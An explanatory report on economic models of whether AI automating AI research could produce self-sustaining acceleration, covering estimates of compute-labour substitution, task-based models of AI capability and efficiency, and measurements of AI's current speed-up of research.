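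Economists usually count human and AI researchers together as research labour and treat experimental compute, which excludes the chips that run the AI researchers, as the other input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models those chips but leaves out experiments.

### A formula with two inputs

The usual way to combine labour and compute is a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

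K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and R is the research input in Jones's equation. Gamma (γ) is the weight on compute, and sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, not between research tasks that AI can and can't do. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and R = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

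| σ | R with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research input, however many researchers are added. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how this changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a company whose AI researchers multiply in proportion to A while its chips stay fixed. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, still only have to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, no value of r can sustain the acceleration indefinitely. That would require ideas to become easier to find as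 software improved, in which case a fixed human team could also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill work out the middle case for OpenAI, which spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. Compute was therefore 59% of the total, or about 75% after they adjust for equity pay and non-research staff. They use two thirds, which means r has to exceed 3, and all their central estimates are below that.

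### Estimating sigma from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They assume that a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can, so it shifts towards whichever input has become relatively cheaper. The size of the shift gives σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages and the company responds by doubling its compute per researcher, σ is 1. If the company quadruples it, σ is 2, and if the company keeps it the same, σ is 0.

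The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts where these existed, and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of compute as the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for performance. They fitted a separate constant for each company, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time.

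The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and 100 times the labour would raise research input about 35-fold in the example with equal weights.

### When experiments must grow with training runs

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so perhaps researchers need experiments of at least some fraction of the size of the company's largest training runs. The input that matters is then the number of near-frontier experiments the company can afford:

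E = x × K/T

T is the compute the company uses to train its frontier models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's time-horizon forecast, software progress is similarly driven by experimental compute alone.

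An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Over some years, wages stay level, the price of compute falls 10-fold, and a company's research compute per employee rises 400-fold. A 400-fold response to a 10-fold change in price gives a σ of 2.6. But the company's training runs also grew 1,000-fold, so an experiment at a given fraction of their size became 100 times more expensive, and the number the company ran per employee fell 2.5-fold. A 2.5-fold response to a 100-fold change in price gives a σ of 0.2. Both calculations use the same purchases, but the first measures them in units of compute, which got cheaper, and the second in experiments of a fixed relative size, which got more expensive.

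Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

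The last row addresses the possibility that researchers became more productive, which could have raised both their wages and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar. That understates the difference in the first column, where a different calculation of chip prices puts σ below 1, the threshold that determines whether research has a ceiling. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out a value below 1 either.

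The larger problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction stayed constant, getting it wrong would do no harm, but if it drifted, both estimates could be biased. The second estimate, a near-zero σ, is especially fragile. Under a fixed fraction, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the estimate comes entirely from how headcount moved with prices and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI estimate that is very different from a third, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

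Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions in their paper, though they had earlier leaned towards the one with near-frontier experiments. The plain-compute version has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### The minimal economic model

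Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, avoid estimating σ by assuming that it is 1. Their model of AI research is

output = productivity × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Douglas and Verstyuk derived capital's exponent of 0.2 from income shares rather than fitting it to the history of AI. In a competitive industry, each input's share of income equals its exponent, and American research and development organisations pay their employees about 80% of the value the organisations add. That leaves 0.2 for capital, compared with about 0.45 in the economy as a whole. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the average level of productivity, which moves the curve up or down without changing its shape.

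The small exponent explains why, in the study's data, papers and patents in AI doubled only every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. The model fits the growth in papers and patents well over several decades (R² of 0.88 and 0.93) and benchmark results less well (0.66 to 0.79). Benchmark performance has grown much faster than papers, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on the study's index, which is built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

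Douglas and Verstyuk measured compute by the American stock of computers and assumed that AI research used a constant share of it. They doubt this assumption because Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of American investment in computers in 2010 to 18% in 2022. An exponent for research organisations in general also may not suit AI companies, which spend a far larger share of their budgets on machines. With 100 times the labour and the same chips, research input would rise 40-fold at a compute exponent of 0.2, but only 4.6-fold at the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill use.

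The exponent also changes r itself, because it sets how much weight each input gets in past growth. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for compute and staff at OpenAI, the values are:

| Compute exponent | r needed for acceleration | r if A triples each year | r if A grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.67 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

Only one of the six combinations passes. It needs both the small exponent from Douglas and Verstyuk and a growth rate for A well above the historical figure of 3.

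### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that an acceleration with fixed chips would soon stall, illustrating this with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 from a study of American factories. With equal weights on labour and compute, that value caps research at about five times today's pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, replies that such estimates transfer badly to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could raise research labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise around the more abundant input. And they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

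Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the ceiling has little effect at first. Research input rises 6-fold at the bottom of the range and 10-fold at the top with 100 times the labour, but 20-fold and 316-fold with 100,000 times the labour. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

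In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a republished version of the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by three or four. If σ were low, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, which they plainly are not. Whitfill answers that chips also became vastly cheaper, so the growth in quantities means little unless it is compared with the change in prices. Davidson accepts the objection for plain compute but thinks it is weaker for near-frontier experiments, whose number has probably changed much less.

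The dispute therefore depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. One reply is that small experiments can be enough. Researchers already use results from very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and if AI researchers got better at this, x would rise and the same chips would support more useful experiments. Davidson adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen without any visible slowdown in progress. This is evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.5, because research staff grew over the same years and could have made up part of the loss. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge the evidence on compute bottlenecks to be mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments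 have to grow with the largest runs. Small experiments can also miss methods that help only at scale.

Eth and Davidson expect better software to let each experiment use less compute, which would also help. If A doubles, the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments at a fixed level of capability both double. R then doubles for any value of σ, and the threshold for r returns to 1. But the gain disappears if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor, so the ratio K/T does not change.

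This reply also affects the first estimate by Whitfill and Wu. If software made each unit of compute 100 times more useful in the invented example, effective compute became 1,000 times cheaper and its use per employee rose 40,000-fold. That would lower the estimate of σ from 2.6 to 1.5.

There is direct evidence that researchers can also save compute by choosing their experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as selecting training data, with a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote the code in every run. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less compute than the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this multiplier has doubled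 about every three months since December 2025.

In the formula, such a multiplier acts on K, the scarce input, so it helps even when σ is low. With 100 times the labour and a σ of 0.5, making each experiment 2.3 times as productive raises R from 2 to 4.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more reasoning can replace experimental compute. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This reduced the experimental compute it needed by a factor of 1.38 and raised the total cost by 53%. However, the interval for the compute reduction, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no saving.

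These results may not carry over to frontier research. The problems fit on one chip and can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They found no truly new component in 540 final submissions by AI models. The models' final scores, as opposed to the compute they used, showed no acceleration. So far, choosing experiments well has mostly produced known kinds of results with less compute.

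### Proposals for measuring sigma

A company could measure σ directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Ho and Whitfill would assign compute budgets to researchers at random, and would test how often methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment would show whether near-frontier tests are necessary, but only a few companies have enough chips to run it.

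The cheapest study that Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey asking research managers by what factor their progress would increase with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If σ is 1, the product of the first two answers equals the third. A smaller product means that the inputs are complements, and a larger one means that they are substitutes.

Such a survey would probably be too imprecise. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research input 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. With ten times the researchers, the increases are 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold, a gap that might well show up in a trial. AI labour makes tenfold increases affordable, so using it may be the most practical way to get a clear answer. A trial of a few weeks could still underestimate σ because the teams would have little time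 to change how they work.

Accounting data would also help estimate σ. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute as a share of their research and development spending, which they could easily calculate from existing budgets. As chips get cheaper relative to staff, this share should rise if σ is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the share would rise as they took over human work, whatever the value of σ. Companies would therefore have to report the compute used for experiments separately from the compute that runs these systems.

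## Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

A company that knew how much compute its AI researchers used would still have to decide how to count them. Jones's equation combines all research effort into one quantity, R, so enough weak researchers can always equal a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

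The problem matters because higher software efficiency mainly lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher. If no copy can do what Radford does, a million of them may not help much. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) says such models describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But that reasoning assumes AI already does research as well as people. Until it does, a model that counts only copies could overstate progress.

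### A model of research tasks

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α (alpha), which is its capability. Its efficiency, ν (nu), is the research output it produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A company with L human researchers and a fixed stock Z of chips for running AI has X = νZ of AI labour, measured in human-researcher equivalents.

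The tasks are complements, so doing more of one makes up poorly for neglecting another. The elasticity of substitution σ, here between research tasks, is therefore between 0 and 1. If the company divides its people and chips among the tasks as well as it can, its research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below X/(L + X). Above that point, AI labour is spread so thinly that people go back to helping with the automated tasks, and R is simply L + X.

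With σ at 0.5, research output compared with that of the human team alone is:

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 |

When AI can do half the tasks, as in the example of the first-year students, increasing its labour from 100 to 10,000 times that of the human team achieves almost nothing, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% doesn't help either if AI labour is only 10 times human labour, since the company has no more labour than before.

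*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, an earlier task model by the economist Benjamin F. Jones, also makes the effect of AI depend on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli adds a feedback loop in which research produces better AI.

### Why both have to improve fast enough

Two ceilings limit research output in the table. The first is L + X, the total labour available. The second is L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), the most output the human researchers could support if AI labour were unlimited. When σ is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the second ceiling.

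Tadepalli then assumes that better technology, A, raises both ceilings at constant elasticities. AI labour grows in proportion to A^η (eta), and the human-only share shrinks as A^(−μ) (mu). After a long period of growth, the first ceiling rises as A^η and the second as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research output follows whichever rises more slowly. Call that exponent m. Putting R = A^m into Jones's equation gives

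growth of A = constant × A^(λm − β)

where λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Growth keeps speeding up only if λm is greater than β. Since m is the smaller of the two exponents, both of these conditions must hold:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research input doubles, the same role r plays in the earlier models. Capability returns are how many times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in input.

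If r_E is 3 and r_C is 0.8, AI labour soon becomes plentiful, but the tasks that still need humans limit research and growth slows. If r_E is 0.8 and r_C is 3, AI learns to do almost everything, but a fixed stock of chips can't supply enough labour to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. More efficient AI is the only source of extra researchers in the model, much as population growth is in Jones's original theory.

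In this model, the share of research that only humans can do shrinks but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion.

The model only partly solves the problem of the students. Within a task that AI can do, Tadepalli counts better work as higher efficiency, so enough adequate work still equals a small amount of excellent work. This is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, though it is less plausible for choosing a research direction than for writing test code.

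### The calibration

Each return is a ratio of growth rates, as in the naive method for estimating r. To get the return for efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate (0.92 log points a year) by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories (0.86), which gives 1.07.

The capability calculation starts with METR's 50% time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown by 1.93 log points a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimates imply that software caused 46% of that growth, or 0.89 log points. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Software progress should therefore reduce the human-only share by about 1.16 log points a year, or 69%. With σ at 0.61, the value used in *GATE*, a fall of about 0.34 log points a year, or 28%, would be enough to keep pace with the growth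 of research input. The expected fall is 3.45 times that in log points.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

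The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for σ and for the task-length estimate extend much further down than up. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of draws. Only efficiency is too slow in 37%, only capability is too slow in 7%, and both are too slow in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an acceleration, and other reasonable ranges would change it. In the efficiency rate of 0.92, inference prices get half the weight and three estimates based on training compute get a sixth each. One of the three is only 0.09 log points a year, the scale-independent gain in experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, which left out better data. If that estimate were dropped and the other weights scaled up, r_E would be 1.26 and would exceed 1 in roughly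 70% of draws.

The compute needed to run a model falls roughly with the square root of the compute needed to train it. If the three training estimates therefore count for half as much, r_E drops to 0.87.

### Which input causes most of the uncertainty

Tadepalli also calculates which measurement would most reduce uncertainty about the model's outcome. Each draw scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if they don't. The variance of these scores is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Tadepalli then fixes one input at a known value, lets the others vary, and averages the remaining variance over all the values that input could take. The percentage by which the variance falls is that input's share of the uncertainty.

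| Input | Share of uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research input | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | Under 1% |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, learned together | 24% |

None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produce an acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 31% left after the 45% and 24% depends on combinations, since a given rate of efficiency growth may be enough to produce an acceleration if staff numbers grew slowly but too little if they grew quickly.

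Errors in the inputs to capability seldom change the outcome here because r_C is usually well above 1. They would matter much more if the true value of r_C were near 1. The analysis also measures only uncertainty about the six inputs, not uncertainty from the choice of model.

### Using time horizon to measure automation

The high value of r_C depends on converting task length into automated work. Tadepalli assumes that an AI model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. In METR's data, success instead falls gradually as tasks get longer. METR's tasks also tend to be tidier than real research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring. As METR (2026) points out, the time-horizon measure doesn't fully specify how much compute or money an AI may use, so a model can get credit for a task that a person would do more cheaply.

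The conversion also depends on how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). A larger k means fewer very long tasks, so lengthening the horizon automates more of the remaining work. The baseline k of 1.31 comes from the METR tasks that took people more than four hours.

There are only 15 such tasks, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, k is 0.52, each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and r_C falls to about 1.4, which is still above 1. If σ were also 0, the bottom of its range, r_C would fall to about 0.5.

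The data also include few long tasks, because METR has to pay skilled people to complete them to measure human times. Research projects can take months, so further automation would depend on a part of the distribution that nobody has measured.

Companies can measure the automated share more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The company's researchers sorted this work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area.

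Tadepalli could not use these figures to estimate k because Anthropic published only totals, but they allow a rough check. If work that Claude leads counts as automated, the human-only share fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, or by 0.58 log points a year. The baseline assumptions imply about 2.5 log points a year before removing the contribution of training compute. Using 0.58 instead gives an r_C of about 0.8, too low for acceleration.

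This check covers one company for six months. It is also biased downwards at first, because the human-only share can't shrink by much while AI does almost none of the work. If Claude led 60% of the work by February 2027, the same calculation for the second six months would give 1.7. So capability may be less safely above the threshold than 3.45 implies. Another year of Anthropic's figures would be more informative than a better fit to 15 tasks.

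### Headcount and experimental compute

Both returns are calculated by dividing by staff growth at leading laboratories, and a different measure can change the result. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would raise r_E to 4.4. Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and compute, which grows by 1.15 log points a year, would lower r_E to 0.80. The simulation allows for the second possibility but not the first.

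Measuring research input by headcount also reintroduces the problem the model is meant to solve, because it counts a new graduate and Alec Radford as one researcher each. If laboratories hired their best people early and less experienced ones later, effective research input grew more slowly than headcount, and both returns are higher than their calibrated values. Both are lower if later hires were better than earlier ones.

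The most important omission is experimental compute, without which the model can't represent a company with plenty of capable AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli accepts this and describes the paper as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an acceleration. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips would impose a third ceiling. With the other inputs unchanged, a third condition could only reduce the 49%.

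AI that was much better than any person at choosing experiments could have the opposite effect. The model represents this only as higher efficiency on one task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could become very good at improving AI software without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop, so software efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere did not.

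Broad capabilities can accelerate too only if they keep responding to better software. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, software accelerates if a 1% rise in A increases the speed of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1%. Suppose the increase is 1.2%, but each 1% rise in A also weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capabilities grow more and more slowly while software accelerates. This could happen if work outside software needs data that better algorithms can't supply. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

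Progress can be uneven within AI development as well. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The compute needed for the same work falls from 1 to 0.505, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further gains in the first process then add almost nothing to overall efficiency until the second improves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period in which progress meets the test for acceleration only temporarily. They expect the largest early gains where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and smaller ones where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

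### When AI uses up the easy improvements

AI may also run out of improvements that it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If agents can reach a share q of the possible improvements, the share still undiscovered is

remaining = q e^(−uH − vG) + (1 − q) e^(−uH)

where H and G are spending on people and agents, and u and v are the rates at which they find improvements. Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find those five times as fast per dollar as people do:

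| Budget | People alone find | Agents alone find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 37% |
| 1 | 63% | 40% |
| 2 | 86% | 40% |

One agent can be as good as one person on a small budget, but two agents are not as good as two people. With a budget of 1, the company does best by spending about 0.2 on agents and the rest on people. It then finds 66% of the improvements instead of 63%. Each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, and then people continue at their old proportional rate. Progress could still look smooth if companies release new models often.

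A single value of A can't represent this, because two programs can be equally efficient while only one has easy improvements left. Cunningham and Shetty therefore track both what agents can reach and what remains beyond their reach. Tadepalli objects that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant and so leave out efficiency.

In the apple-picking model, agents can still set off an acceleration if the improvements they find extend their reach. This requires the number of new improvements within each extra unit of reach, multiplied by the reach gained from each improvement, to exceed 1. Whether it does depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain, which nobody knows. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version only as a proof of concept.

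METR tested a related prediction on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. It gave each of six AI models five days and up to $10,000 of computing to improve on the March 2026 record. Interviews with contributors suggested that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The best two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the record by about 1.5% and 1%, while the two oldest made no gains that held up when METR repeated the measurements.

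From these results, METR calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and agents would make equal progress. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while the whole contest took about $250,000 of human labour. The horizons are sensitive to the cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, the horizon would be $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

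These diminishing returns fit the apple-picking model, as does the finding that people's cost per 1% gain stayed about the same while training speed doubled. But the newer agents' gains kept rising slowly as spending reached thousands of dollars, so they had not clearly hit a ceiling. METR also gave agents no human help and let them run many probably wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. It tested no models newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Repeating the test with each new generation would show how quickly agents' reach is growing, which matters more for an acceleration than where any one generation stops.

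## How strongly AI already speeds up AI research

The NanoGPT contest tested agents that worked alone, but AI companies have so far mostly used AI to assist their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues trace how an improvement moves through a feedback loop to judge whether this help could lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better software.

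### A condition with three elasticities

With staff and chips held fixed, progress accelerates if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The returns to research, r, are the growth of software efficiency (A) divided by the growth of research input (R). Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each ECI point counts as the same proportional gain. The response of capability to efficiency is then the number of ECI points gained when A rises by one log point. The response of research effort to capability is the proportional rise in R for each ECI point.

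Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because A and research input both grew about threefold a year. They put the response of capability at 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute. They treat software efficiency and compute as interchangeable, so doubling either adds about 4.5 ECI points.

They have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with ECI, so they calculate how much it would have to rise. Each ECI point would have to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

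For comparison, they look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or a productivity gain of about 9% per point.

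The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Doubling A would then add 4.5 ECI points and raise research effort by 48%. With r at 1, research effort would have to double to keep A growing at the same rate, so progress would slow unless the company added people or chips.

The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. The condition also assumes that A raises research effort only through capability, which leaves out that better software makes models cheaper to run, so a company can use more copies.

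### What happens if efficiency grew faster

Cunningham and colleagues use the historical figure of threefold growth in A, which is at the low end of the published estimates. The table below uses their formula to show what other values would imply. Each row has a different gain in research effort over the same 16 points, while research input still grows threefold a year and the response of capability stays at 6.5.

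| Gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength if A grows 3 times a year | 6 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 1.7 times | 3.3% | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

If the fourfold gain is right, the loop passes the threshold of 1 once A grows more than about 7-fold a year, which is well inside the published range. If the true gain is only twofold, even 20-fold annual growth in A is not enough.

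But the growth of A and the response of capability can't vary independently. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. If A also grew sevenfold a year, a response of 6.5 would mean that capability rose by about 22 ECI points a year. Anthropic's models gained only about 15 points a year before October 2025 on AECI, the company's internal version of the index. Lowering the response to 4.3 would reconcile the figures, but it would also reduce the loop strength to 0.67 again. A higher growth rate for A therefore supports the case for acceleration less than the table suggests.

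### Why the fourfold figure is probably too high

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks and could use AI on a random selection of them. The developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

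That slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that newer models speed developers up, but that the trial method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, so the raw results probably understated the gain. The gap between developers' beliefs and their measured speed is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

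Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring of 2026, the median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing.

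Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Greenblatt considers a gain that large very unlikely. The AI Futures Project cites Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7-fold gain for AI research labor as a whole.

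Output measures have similar problems. Anthropic's engineers each produced 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Even a true fourfold gain in labor would not quadruple research effort, because research also needs compute for experiments. In a simple model by Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so four times the labor gives about 2.1 times the progress, close to the figure in the second row of the table.

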